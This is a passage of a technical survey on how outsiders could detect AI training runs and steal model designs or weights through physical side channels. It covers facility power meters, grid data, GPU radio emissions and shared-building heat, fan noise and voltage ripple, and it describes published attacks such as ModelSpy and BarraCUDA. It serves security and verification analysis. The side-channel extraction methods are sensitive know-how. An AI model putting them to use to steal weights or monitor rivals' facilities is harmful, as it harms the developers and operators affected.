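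The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier did nearly as well with one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. That is still thousands of times faster than the facility meters take readings, and the power supplies would smooth out most of this detail before it reached a meter.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used much slower readings. Once a second, they read nine of the counters that Nvidia's GPUs keep of their own activity, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic to and from the rest of the server. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that this method identified training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. The result shows that one reading a second can be enough when several different measurements are combined, but an outside meter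 provides only one of the nine, power.

Kimpson's own experiment comes closest to continuous surveillance. It recorded the current of one H200 for 23.4 hours and fitted a detector only to recordings of inference and idling, so that anything unlike them raised an alarm. On the test day, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training that counted towards the result, typically within three seconds of their start. The bursts lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the model had only 168 million weights, so the experiment was much smaller in scale than training a leading model on a cluster.

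### What carries over to a spy

These studies were meant for inspectors checking an agreement on AI, who can choose the meter, attach it where the signal is strong and inspect the site beforehand. A spy has to work with whatever readings already exist or can be stolen. This rules out most of what the single-GPU studies achieved, because clamping a probe to a GPU requires access to the inside of the server, and reading the GPU's counters requires running software on the server.

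Kimpson's detector is less portable than it first appears, because it depends on knowing what a site was doing while its "normal" activity was recorded. An inspector can supervise those first recordings, but a spy who records a site for a few weeks and then waits for a change can only guess what the site was doing. When Kimpson added 18 recordings of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the detector no longer detected one of the training runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

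A spy's task is often easier than the task in these studies. All of the research groups also tested operators who try to disguise training, with mixed results, but a company that trains openly has no reason to disguise it. The spy may already know from news reports that a site trains models, and can watch for months instead of five minutes. The result from the facility meter applies best to spying, provided that the simulation is roughly right.

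The spy mostly learns the timing of a training run, because the cadence would appear when the run starts, stop when a failure interrupts it and disappear for good when it ends. A lasting change in cadence would suggest that the company had changed the model, the amount of text in each step or the number of processors. The same readings also give a rough idea of how much computing went into the run.

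### From power to training compute

The amount of computing in a training run is a simple product:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. An image of the cooling equipment can suggest how many chips a site could hold, but a power reading shows how much equipment is in use.

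Suppose that a site draws an average of 60 megawatts for 90 days while it trains one model. If cooling and other overheads add 20% to the power of the computers, the computers draw 50 megawatts. Parshall estimates that an H100 uses about 1 kilowatt in practice, including its share of the server. The site would then have 50,000 of them at work. An H100 can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days are 7.78 million seconds. At 40% utilization:

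50,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

This is above the 10²⁶ operations at which a US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report a model.

The meter contributes little to the error in this estimate. Utilization could easily be 30 or 50%, which changes the result by about a quarter in either direction. An H100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. By Parshall's figures, Nvidia's GB200 chips need only about half as much power as H100s for the same computing. Someone who didn't know the utilization, the number format or the type of chip could put the total anywhere from about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 7.7 × 10²⁶. A company's choice of chip is often public, which would narrow this range considerably.

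Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined the same problem formally. They write a machine's power as

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, P₀ is the power that doesn't go into computing and r is the energy that one operation takes. The trouble is that r isn't a constant. It varies with the number format, the voltage and even the values that the chip multiplies, so a little expensive computing and a lot of cheap computing can draw exactly the same power.

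The researchers used measurements on A100s to calculate how much extra computing an energy reading could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because undeclared work may use a faster format. This worst case assumes the least favorable value of every unknown, and a real machine might not be able to reach all of those values at once. A schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 41%. An inspector with more information, such as one who could rerun the declared work under the same conditions, could reduce the amount that can't be ruled out to 5.9%.

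A spy can't rerun the work, but the operator is also unlikely to pick number formats in order to mislead, so the error for an ordinary run should be well below the worst case. A power reading may be good enough for someone who only wants to know whether a rival's next model will take three times as much computing as its last, especially if the rival uses the same chips for both.

The cadence adds one more clue. In the example, the site performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. If one step takes one second, that is also the amount of computing in a step. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a short piece of text:

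operations per step ≈ 6 × weights × tokens per step

The weights multiplied by the tokens per step would then be about 3.3 × 10¹⁸. This fits both a model with a trillion weights that reads 3.3 million tokens in each step and one with 300 billion weights that reads 11 million. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the product includes only the weights used. An observer can't tell the two models apart from power readings alone, but one who learned either the number of weights or the tokens per step from a leak or a company statement could calculate the other.

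### Who could obtain the readings

The electricity company is the obvious source of data on a facility's power draw. A typical commercial meter samples voltage and current thousands of times a second but stores only a total for each interval. The table lists the main kinds of record, mostly from Parshall's account of American equipment.

| Record | Readings | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Billing data | One every 15 minutes or hour | Average load, start and end of a run, long interruptions |
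| The utility's control system | One every few seconds | At best, training steps of about ten seconds or more |
| Synchrophasors, time-stamped measurements of voltage and current on the grid | 1 to 60 a second | The cadence |
| Newer meters that can run added software | One a second or faster, inside the meter | The cadence, if someone programs the meter to report it |

More than 80% of American commercial and industrial meters can collect the first kind of record. Its readings are too infrequent to show the cadence, but they are enough for the compute estimate above, which needs only the average load and the dates. Sacramento's utility has shared such data with police, giving them lists of customers with an average load above 3.8 kilowatts as possible cannabis growers. An employee with access to the billing system, or a hacker who broke into it, could look up a training site just as easily.

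Outside pilot projects, Parshall found no American utility that collects readings from commercial meters more than once a second. The obstacle is mostly communication, since many of the relays that protect power lines could already send synchrophasor data if utilities configured them to. The newer meters made up about 4% of American smart meters in 2021, and an industry forecast put them above 25% by 2030. Utilities can install software on them remotely, which also makes them attractive to hackers. Their radio links are too slow to carry every reading from every meter, but a program that reported only the cadence would send very little data.

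Grid operators do see training loads in practice. The utility Dominion's year of synchrophasor measurements, which revealed a data-center oscillation of 0.4 cycles per second, is the best evidence that the rhythm is still detectable after passing through a real facility's power equipment. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* describes another case, in which Dominion detected an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles per second that lasted about two hours. It came from an area full of data centers, and the owner of one confirmed that its backup power units were the cause. This oscillation was unrelated to training, but the case shows that grid sensors can help identify a single site.

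The cadence remains visible farther from the site when the line carries less other load. Parshall added recorded training jobs to real measurements from two research campuses in California. Mains electricity arrives on three wires, each with its own phase. When the 16-GPU fine-tuning job drew from only one phase, a detector found it in nearly every hour, even on a supply of 5.5 megavolt-amperes (roughly 5 megawatts) that served many buildings. When the job drew evenly from all three, as a large site normally would, the other load mostly masked it.

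For an evenly spread job, Parshall calculated that the swing would have to be 2.2 to 11 times larger, depending on the line, for the detector to find it in 80% of hours. That is about 0.4 to 1.6% of the load on each line. A large training site would easily exceed this on its own supply line, where its swing could be 20% or more of the load. If the same percentages held at a larger scale, a 10-megawatt swing would be detectable in a total load of 0.6 to 2.5 gigawatts, as much as a city uses. This extrapolates a long way from two campuses, but it is at least consistent with Dominion's experience.

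Backup batteries, switchboards and rack power units inside the site often measure the load that passes through them, so an intruder who controlled them might be able to track the power draw of individual halls or racks. This would be an intrusion rather than passive collection, although it would leave no trace on the processors. The detection studies barely cover this route because they assume the readings can be trusted. In a shared building, another tenant may also detect the load from small voltage changes in the common supply.

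### Smoothing the load

Data centers have begun to smooth out these swings to protect the grid, rather than to guard against spying. Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), AI training campuses now range from 300 megawatts to 10 gigawatts. Their power draw changes within seconds, while some of the controls that balance the grid take minutes. The rate of the swings is also a problem, because generators in distant parts of a grid can oscillate against each other roughly 0.1 to 1 times per second, and a large load that pulses at the same rate can amplify the oscillation.

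Choukse and colleagues, from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, addressed the problem in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025). According to Parshall's summary of their findings, most of the fluctuation in one large H100 job was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, and the rhythm depended on job size. In large jobs, power could fall almost to its idle level during the exchange. These findings are important support for the cadence signature because they come from companies that run such clusters.

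The paper describes two ways to smooth the load at the processors. Software can give the GPUs pointless work whenever they would otherwise wait, which slows training by less than 5% but wastes energy. For the recorded 16-GPU job, Parshall puts the waste at about 11% of the GPUs' consumption. Nvidia's GB200 generation can instead smooth the load in hardware by keeping a GPU's power from falling below a chosen floor, which can be set as high as 90% of the rated power. In a simulation, the energy overhead was 10.5%.

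A third approach is to store energy near the racks. The store charges while the processors wait and discharges while they compute. Jensen and colleagues designed their EasyRider power supply along these lines, with capacitors and coils for the fastest changes and batteries for the slower ones. If the power alternates between two levels, the amount of energy that the store has to absorb and return in each step is

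energy = swing × length of step × fraction at high power × fraction at low power

For the 16-GPU job this gives about 6 kilojoules, close to the 5.3 that Parshall calculated from the recording. For a job on 50,000 GPUs whose power drops by 28 megawatts for 0.3 seconds of every second, it gives 5.9 megajoules (1.6 kilowatt-hours), or about 120 joules per GPU. Nvidia's newer GB300 racks can already store 65 joules per GPU. Storing this much energy is easier than building equipment that can deliver and absorb megawatts about once a second for months without wearing out.

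Nobody seems to have tested any of this as concealment on a real installation. Kimpson and colleagues came closest, with a simulated power path that removed 90 to 100% of the signal in a band around the cadence. Their tracker still found 45 to 63% of the runs. But they didn't model an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely, and they accept that such a store would erase the cadence.

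Smoothing that satisfies a grid operator may still leave a swing large enough for an eavesdropper to detect. With the floor at 90%, the draw of a GPU that peaks at its rated power would still swing by about 10% of that rating. If the GPUs at a site were rated at 50 megawatts in total, the remaining swing would be 5 megawatts, or 8% of a 60-megawatt load. In Parshall's tests, a swing of 0.4 to 1.6% was enough. Smoothing on the chip alone therefore probably wouldn't hide a training run from someone who could read the site's own meter several times a second. Energy storage could hide it much better. The line filters that keep radio-frequency signals off power cables wouldn't help, because this signal is too slow for them to block.

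Even perfect smoothing would leave the average load unchanged. A spy with billing data could still see when the site became busy and estimate how much computing it did, but could not tell whether it was training or answering users' requests. To hide the start and end of a run, the operator would have to power the site from a battery for the whole run or keep the processors busy all the time.

Energy storage would hinder a spy more than an inspector. An inspector could insist on a second meter, either between the store and the processors or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. A spy who depends on readings from the grid has neither option.

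## Radio and magnetic emissions from the processors

A GPU gives off radio waves and magnetic fields that change with its work, and they carry much finer detail than a power meter at the gate can record. Researchers have worked out most of a neural network's design from the emissions of a single graphics card, measured from a few meters away. Weights are far harder to recover, and the experiments that clearly recovered them needed a probe almost touching the chip, inputs that the attacker knew or chose, and very small models. None of the studies below measured a training hall, where thousands of processors emit at once.

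### How computing produces emissions

A processor computes by switching transistors, and every switch moves a little charge. Different operations switch different numbers of transistors, so the current changes with the work. A current produces a magnetic field around its wire, and a changing current also sends out radio waves. In the near field, close to the source, the magnetic part is strong and clean but fades within centimeters. In the far field only the radio wave remains, which is weaker but travels much farther. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, estimate the boundary with a common formula:

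distance = 2 × D² ÷ λ

D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 centimeters across that emits at a wavelength of 12 centimeters, the boundary is about 1 centimeter from the chip. The true boundary may be farther out, because the part that radiates may be larger than the chip.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recorded the near field with a cheap sensor a few millimeters from a GPU's power cable. A neural network runs layer by layer, and the GPU has to finish one operation before it starts the next. The signal dropped sharply in the pause between operations, which divided the recording into one segment per operation. The shape of a segment depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but not on the values of the numbers being processed. This is the main reason a network's design leaks much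 more readily than its weights.

The strongest far-field signals come from clocks, the regular pulses that keep a chip's circuits in step. A clock that never changed would reveal very little. But the card's other activity changes the strength of the clock's signal, much as speech changes the strength of the wave from an AM radio station:

received signal = clock wave × activity of the card

Once a receiver removes the regular wave, the remaining signal reflects the processor's activity. The GPU's memory clock is particularly noticeable, and memory traffic differs between layer types.

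Radio-interference rules limit how strong a signal may be at any one frequency. Manufacturers therefore vary the clock's frequency slightly, which splits one strong signal into 100 or more weak ones at nearby frequencies. The energy is still there, and a receiver can add the weak signals together again. *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this and recovered patterns that were invisible in the raw recording. Processors that meet the interference rules can therefore still leak information, as van Eck's terminals did.

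A GPU also changes its clock speed and voltage to save energy. The power that goes into switching is roughly proportional to both:

switching power ∝ voltage² × frequency

Lowering voltage and frequency by 20% each would cut this power by almost half. Whenever the memory clock changes speed, its signal disappears at one frequency and appears at another. Zhan and colleagues found that they could tell what a computer was doing from these jumps alone.

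On the Nvidia cards in the study, fixing the clock speed produced a steady signal whose strength followed the memory traffic, and this signal revealed more than the jumps in clock speed had. With an RTX 3060, the researchers' accuracy at recognizing websites rose from 63.9% to 89.1%. AI work has much the same effect as fixing the clock. *CLAIRVOYANCE*, by Liang, Zhan and colleagues, reports that an Nvidia GPU running a neural network goes to a high clock speed and stays there.

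### Recognizing what a card is doing

The easiest task for an attacker is to identify which of a limited number of known activities a processor is running. Zhan and colleagues recorded emissions from six consumer graphics cards made by AMD and Nvidia while a browser opened 50 popular websites. With one Nvidia card, their classifier identified the website 93.2% of the time from 6 meters away, compared with 2% for guessing. The office was too small to test longer distances. A plaster wall absorbed at most 1.3 dB, about a quarter of the signal's power, and 15 centimeters of concrete absorbed 4.3 to 8.6 dB, or up to 86%.

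The classifier's accuracy depended on training it under conditions similar to the target's. A classifier trained on recordings of an RTX 3060 under Linux was right only 4.3% of the time when tested on the same card under Windows. Training on recordings from both systems fixed this, but a spy can't do that without knowing what software a facility runs and getting a copy of it.

The far-field recordings in *Kraken* also clearly show each pass through a language model, so a listener can count the tokens it generates. These studies did not try to distinguish training from inference. Doing so should be possible for a single card at close range, because Gargiulo and Kulp did it using the supply current, which produces the magnetic field.

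### Recovering a design

Maia and colleagues reconstructed complete designs, including a 101-layer image network, but their sensor had to be inside the computer. Liang and colleagues recorded emissions from 2 meters away and through an office wall. They identified the main layers of two image networks largely by eye. The length of each layer's segment in the recording then helped them infer its settings. For example, one convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, lasted about 27,500 samples with 64 filters and about 52,800 with 128. Layers that finished quickly were hard to tell apart, and the pattern wasn't visible at all with very small inputs.

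Xiao, Feng and colleagues automated the process with ModelSpy, a system they presented in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. ModelSpy uses a GPU's far-field radio emissions during inference, which get stronger and weaker with memory traffic. The average recording lasts only 0.12 seconds.

A neural network then reconstructs the design in stages. It first labels every moment of the recording with a type of layer, using the whole recording as context because a faint stretch is easier to identify when the layers around it are known. A new layer begins where the label changes. Separate estimators then predict the layer's settings, such as filter size or the width of a transformer layer, at every moment of the layer, and ModelSpy takes the most common estimate for each setting.

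Such a system needs many labelled examples, and radio recordings are slow to label. ModelSpy was therefore trained first on logs of GPU memory traffic from 2,300 designs. The software that records and automatically labels these logs runs only on the attacker's own cards. ModelSpy was then trained on radio recordings from 260 designs and tested on another 260. All the cards were consumer models, three from Nvidia's RTX 30 series and two from the RTX 40 series.

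| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Moments of the recording with the right type of layer | 97.6% |
| Corrections needed per true layer | 0.14 |
| Layer settings that were right | 94.0% |

The first figure slightly overstates the system's accuracy, because long layers fill most of a recording and short ones hardly count. The number of corrections counts every layer equally. On average, a sequence of 100 layers would need 14 insertions, deletions or substitutions to match the true one. The rate was about 9 per 100 for variants of BERT, an early language model, and about 20 per 100 for the 101-layer image network. These mistakes may not matter much to a thief, because when the researchers rebuilt four image networks from ModelSpy's output and trained them on the original data, each came within one percentage point of the original's accuracy.

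The figures in the table were measured at 1 meter. Xiao and colleagues give 6 meters as the working distance, but this is close to where the method fails. With one of the cards, the share of moments labelled correctly fell from 97.1% to about 87% at 5 meters and 42.3% at 7 meters. In open air, the received power halves between those two distances, so a loss of only 3 dB was enough to make the method fail.

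ModelSpy also worked from the next room, still labelling more than 90% of moments correctly through wood, glass and concrete. Its accuracy for settings fell only from 88.4% to 85.7% behind concrete. These tests seem to have been done from about 1 meter away, the study's default distance. The concrete wall that Zhan and colleagues measured weakened the signal by at least 4.3 dB, so ModelSpy would probably not work through concrete from 6 meters away. With a larger antenna, however, it worked from more than 10 meters away in a preliminary test.

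ModelSpy's accuracy also depended on how closely its training data matched the target. When trained on a card from one generation and tested on a card from the other, it labelled 70.5% of moments correctly on average. When trained on models running in PyTorch and tested on models running in TensorFlow, another common AI software library, it labelled 66.9% correctly. It also has trouble identifying kinds of layers that were not in its training data, which is an obstacle to using it on a company's secret new design.

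Large language models may be easier to reconstruct in one respect, because they usually repeat nearly the same block of layers dozens of times. A few numbers describe their basic design, and a listener could correct mistakes by comparing the blocks. Xiao and colleagues show that these repeated blocks are visible in the emissions of a card running Llama, Meta's openly available model, but they present reconstructing large models as a possible extension of their work.

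### How correlation analysis tests a guess

The value of a single weight affects a chip's emissions far less than the kind of operation does. Researchers find the value with correlation analysis, a method first used to attack cipher chips. The attacker records the emissions many times while the chip multiplies the secret weight by known inputs. For every possible value of the weight, the attacker then calculates the products and predicts the current. In one common model, a chip draws more current to handle a number with more ones in its binary form. Another model counts the bits that change when a new number overwrites an old one.

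The attacker compares each set of predictions, *p*, with the measurements, *m*:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) ÷ √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²]

The bars stand for averages. The correlation *r* is 1 if the predictions and measurements rise and fall together perfectly, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the weight is 3, 5 or 9, and the attacker measures the current for the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the weight is 5, the products are 5, 15, 25 and 35. In binary these are 101, 1111, 11001 and 100011, which contain two, four, three and three ones.

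| | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured current | 5.1 | 8.8 | 7.2 | 6.9 | |
| Ones if the weight is 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Ones if the weight is 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.996 |
| Ones if the weight is 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.48 |

For a weight of 5, the predictions differ from their average by −1, 1, 0 and 0. The measurements differ from their average by −1.9, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1. The formula gives 3.7 ÷ √(2 × 6.9) = 0.996, so 5 is clearly the best guess.

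Real measurements are much noisier, because a GPU does thousands of other things at the same time. The number of recordings the attacker needs grows roughly with 1 ÷ r², where r is the correlation of the right guess, so if noise cuts r to a tenth, the attacker needs about 100 times as many recordings. The weight also has to stay the same across all of them.

### Recovering weights

As far as Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) knew, *BarraCUDA* was the first work to recover weights from a GPU through its physical emissions. They held a probe over the chips of two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. From the older board, they extracted 9,564 of an image network's millions of parameters. This took up to 20 million recordings, collected over 10 days. The analysis then took about six minutes per weight, which comes to 40 days for all 9,564, although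 the work could be split among many computers.

*Kraken* extended the attack to tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Tensor cores run many multiplications at once, which normally adds noise. But in the researchers' test, 16 of the simultaneous results depended on the same weight and different inputs. The researchers predicted the combined effect of all 16, which let them use part of that noise as signal.

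With the probe at the chip of the newer Jetson board, the researchers recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They chose the inputs and set three of every four to zero, so that each result depended on only one weight.

The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another. For one weight, combining measurements from three moments reduced the number to just over 10,000. The paper contrasts its averages with the millions of recordings that the earlier attack required. However, *BarraCUDA* reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the same type of board, so the improvement may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The new attack did have to work against tensor cores and a clock almost 50% faster.

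The far-field test in *Kraken* was more exploratory. The target was an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running a Llama model with a billion weights. The antenna was 100 centimeters from the chip, behind glass. The researchers made 500 recordings for each of 4,000 inputs and averaged each group of 500, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 27 dB. They assumed they already knew seven of the eight weights that together determined a result, and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 possible values.

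The paper gives one example from each of three weight matrices. The true value ranked 1st for one, 5th for another and 12th for the third. By chance it would usually have ranked hundreds or thousands of places down, so weights do seem to affect the emissions at that distance. But only one of the three top guesses was right, and three examples are too few to establish a success rate.

A real attacker would not know the other seven weights. The researchers calculate that recovering each weight could then require testing up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion. The attacker would also have to hold the combined contribution of the other seven constant while varying the input to the eighth. This is difficult with a language model, because it converts each token into a fixed list of numbers that the user can't adjust one by one. The researchers say that exploiting the far-field leak isn't practical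 yet.

They also point out that a thief may not need every weight. Many companies adapt an openly available model by training a relatively small set of additional weights, and only these are secret. Stealing such a set doesn't help a thief who wants a model trained from scratch.

An attack on a much simpler chip shows how much a GPU's parallel work protects it. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a single weight with 99% success from only 171 recordings of a microcontroller's power draw. The microcontroller handled the network's multiplications one after another and ran at 7.37 million cycles per second. The RTX 4090's clock is about 350 times faster. The attackers also chose the inputs, knew the network's design and had practiced with 50,000 recordings of the same board.

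### From one card to a training hall

These studies tested consumer cards, which connect to their memory through wires on the circuit board, and the memory clock produced the strongest emissions. Data-center GPUs for AI generally have their memory in the same package as the processor, with much shorter connections, so this signal is probably weaker. Metal cooling plates, server cases and racks should weaken it further. Even in an all-metal case, though, every card that Zhan and colleagues tested was detectable from 3 meters or more in many directions.

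Correlation analysis also needs known inputs and fixed weights, which a listener doesn't have during training. At one step a second and one useful recording per step, a listener would need 23 days to collect 2 million recordings, and the weights would have changed long before then. One step can process several batches of text with the same weights, which would speed up collection, but probably not nearly enough. The published methods therefore seem unable to recover weights from radio emissions during training.

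Inference is less safe, because the weights are fixed and an outsider can send prompts to a public model. But the service usually processes those prompts together with other users' text, on a server whose location the outsider doesn't know. Large models are also spread across several GPUs. The near-field attack avoids some of these problems, but someone has to open the server. It also gets harder with bigger chips. According to *BarraCUDA*, an attacker might need a separate probe for each active block of cores on a data-center GPU, if the model is large enough to occupy them all.

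During training, a model's design is more exposed than its weights. The text changes from step to step, but the sequence of layers mostly stays the same, and Maia and colleagues found that the signal depends on the operations, not the values. A listener could therefore average the signal over thousands of steps, whereas ModelSpy was limited to a fraction of a second. The listener would first have to align the steps precisely, which is difficult because their timing drifts.

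Interference from the other processors is the biggest unknown. A hall at Meta's site holds around 4,000 GPUs. If they all did unrelated work and their signals reached the antenna at equal strength, the signal from any one of them would be about 36 dB weaker than the rest combined. ModelSpy failed after losing about 3 dB, and even a busy Wi-Fi router 1 meter from the computer reduced its accuracy by 8 or 9 percentage points. A listener much closer to one card than to the others would pick up that card more clearly, but the cards in a rack are only centimeters apart.

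Zhan and colleagues could tell two similar cards apart because the cards' clocks ran at slightly different frequencies. This probably wouldn't work for a whole hall. Neighboring teeth of the memory clock's comb are at least 30,000 cycles per second apart, and the researchers could distinguish frequencies 100 cycles per second apart, which leaves room for roughly 300 cards. Such fine resolution also requires about 10 milliseconds of signal for each reading. A 101-layer network can finish in about 100 milliseconds, so each reading would mix the signals from several layers.

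But GPUs that train one model don't do unrelated work. In the extreme case where all 4,000 ran the same layer at the same moment, the pattern would be the same on every card, and the received power would be 4,000 times that of a single card. In open air, this would increase the range by a factor of √4,000, or about 63. Parshall's 16 GPUs were almost perfectly in step, but over swings that lasted several seconds, while a layer may last a millisecond or less. In a large run, different GPUs may also process different layers at the same time. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas could separate the cards' signals, but leave this to future work.

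The slower parts of the pattern are therefore the most likely to remain detectable in a hall. A listener outside an unshielded hall might well detect the rhythm of training steps, which the power supply also reveals. Recovering the design would be much harder and would probably require an antenna within a few meters of a rack.

### Countermeasures

The most direct defence is to contain the emissions. *Kraken* concludes that metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without software changes, but this depends on how well the shield is made. When Zhan and colleagues taped shielding fabric to the sides of a computer, the pattern was no longer visible in the raw recording, but their signal processing could still recover it. Shielding does little against someone who can open the server and place a probe inside.

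A facility could also transmit radio noise, but the emissions that ModelSpy uses cover a wide band that overlaps with Wi-Fi. Jamming the whole band could disrupt wireless communication.

Other proposals change the computation. Running a second, meaningless model on the same GPU hides the first one's pattern but takes up computing time. Liang and colleagues suggest adding many short layers that don't affect the result, so that a listener reconstructs the wrong design. To protect weights, a chip can do its multiplications in random order, or mask the numbers by combining them with random values so that the current no longer follows the real ones. Masking slows the computation.

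*BarraCUDA* also describes a defence with lower overhead for some 16-bit calculations. A layer normally adds a constant, called a bias, after summing its products. If it starts the sum with the bias instead, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 2¹⁶ to 2³².

Manufacturers have offered little help so far. Nvidia told Zhan and colleagues that it was continually looking for ways to reduce emissions in future products, and later advised users to prevent physical access. AMD replied that "no effective mitigations or fixes have been identified".

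## Collection from inside the building

A listener outside a training hall has to pick one faint signal out of thousands. A company that rents the next rack has an easier task, because it shares the building's air and electricity with its target. The hosting company's task is easier still, because it can meter every rack and open the servers. Experiments show that tenants can follow their neighbors' power use, and that someone with access to a server can defeat the memory encryption meant to keep the host out. But the experiments on neighbors used small, air-cooled servers, and only some of the results are likely to carry over to AI racks.

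### Rivals under one roof

In colocation, several companies rent space in one data center and bring their own servers. In the Lawfare article *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies now rent space in the same buildings and that hardly anyone has noticed. They write that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide and about a fifth of computing capacity. The overlap is growing in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are investing billions of dollars and American companies also need space. Vacancies are close to zero, so tenants take whatever space they can get, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are.

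The article is mostly about tampering. Local contractors constantly swap servers, and a tenant or technician who visits regularly could plant a device near a rival's rack or replace a component with an altered one. Shah and Feldman don't cite a case of a tenant doing this. Their one precedent is a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024 over its proximity to a nuclear missile base. The argument is still worth taking seriously, because access is the hardest part of most of the attacks described so far, and tenants get it legally through their lease.

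The risk is probably greater for finished models than for models in training. Google and Meta do much of their training in their own buildings, but a company serving users in many countries has more reason to rent space in those countries. Each rented site needs a copy of the weights, which is as useful to a thief as a copy from the training site.

American rules currently do little to stop a company from collecting information about its neighbors in a shared building. A January 2025 rule would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data, and a 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to verify who uses their machines to train AI, but both are effectively dead. Separate servers wouldn't have stopped this collection anyway, because heat, sound and electrical noise pass between servers. Shah and Feldman want minimum standards for access,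 staff screening and hardware vetting, and say AI companies should at least find out who their neighbors are. A dedicated building removes the neighbors, but it is hard to justify for a few racks in Kuala Lumpur.

### Heat, fan noise and voltage

In 2017 and 2018 Mohammad Islam, Shaolei Ren and their colleagues published three studies of what a tenant can learn about its neighbors' power use. They were worried about sabotage. Operators typically sell about 20% more power than they can supply, because tenants rarely all need their full share at once. A malicious tenant could overload the supply by switching to full power while the others were busy, but it would have to know when they were busy. It could find out by passive monitoring, which a spy could use equally well.

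Islam, Ren and Wierman (2017), in *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers*, used heat. Some of the hot air that leaves a server drifts into nearby racks, so a tenant with thermometers at its own air inlets can measure its neighbors' heat. In simplified form:

temperature at a sensor = supply air + Σ (power of each zone × its effect on that sensor) + noise

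One thermometer isn't enough, because a small change nearby looks the same as a large change far away. Suppose each extra kilowatt in zone A warms the first sensor by 0.05 degrees and the second by 0.01, and zone B does the reverse. If the first sensor rises by 0.7 degrees and the second by 1.1, zone A must have added 10 kilowatts and zone B 20. The real calculation also has to allow for the air taking up to 100 seconds to reach the sensors. The researchers used a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts the next readings from its current estimate, then corrects the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error.

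The test used six sensors and real records of server load in a simulated 200-kilowatt hall with 48 racks. The estimate of the neighbors' total power was off by about 3% on average, even though the tenant's model of the airflow was off by 20%. This accuracy is less impressive because much of the load was constant and would have been easy to guess. The filter also took up to 15 minutes to catch up with a large artificial jump in power.

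In *Why Some Like It Loud* (2018), Islam, Yang and colleagues listened to server fans, which spin faster when a server works harder. They filtered out the low rumble of the air conditioning, then split the remaining noise into parts, each from a group of servers that got louder and quieter together. They tested this in a campus data center, where one of the three target tenants was a real rack of servers and the other two were loudspeakers playing recorded fan noise. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) applied the same idea, using a neural network to sort a server's power use into four levels by its sound.

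The third signal, supply voltage, looks the most useful to a spy. A server's power supply contains a circuit that switches on and off 40,000 to 100,000 times a second, which puts a small ripple on the current it draws. Islam and Ren (2018), in *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*, showed that a neighbor on the same wiring can measure this ripple:

ripple in the neighbor's voltage = ripple in the current × resistance of the shared wiring

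The ripple generally grows as the server draws more power. Its frequency is far above the 50 or 60 cycles per second of mains electricity, so a filter can separate the two. The ordinary voltage reading is much less informative, because it mostly follows changes in the grid and the backup power unit.

In a 12-hour test with 13 servers, the strength of the ripple closely followed the power use of each of the three target tenants, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. The researchers could tell the tenants apart because each tenant's power supplies switched at a different rate, around 63,000, 66,000 and 70,000 times a second. They could see when a tenant's power rose and fell, but not how many watts it used.

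| | Heat | Fan noise | Supply voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Simulated hall of 48 racks | One real rack and two loudspeakers | 13 real servers |
| Delay | A minute or more | A minute or more | About a second |
| Range | A few meters | A few meters | The shared wiring |
| Chances to cause an overload that the tenant used | 54% | 54% | 64% |
| Attempts that caused an overload | 53% | 48% | 50% |

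The last two rows measure success at sabotage, so they are only a rough guide to how well a spy would do. In the noise and voltage studies, sabotage was possible about 7% of the time, so random attempts would have succeeded about that often. The tenant also had to space out its attempts to avoid suspicion, which a spy who only listens doesn't have to do. Without that restriction, the tenant could use the voltage signal to detect more than 80% of the opportunities for sabotage.

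### What changes with AI racks

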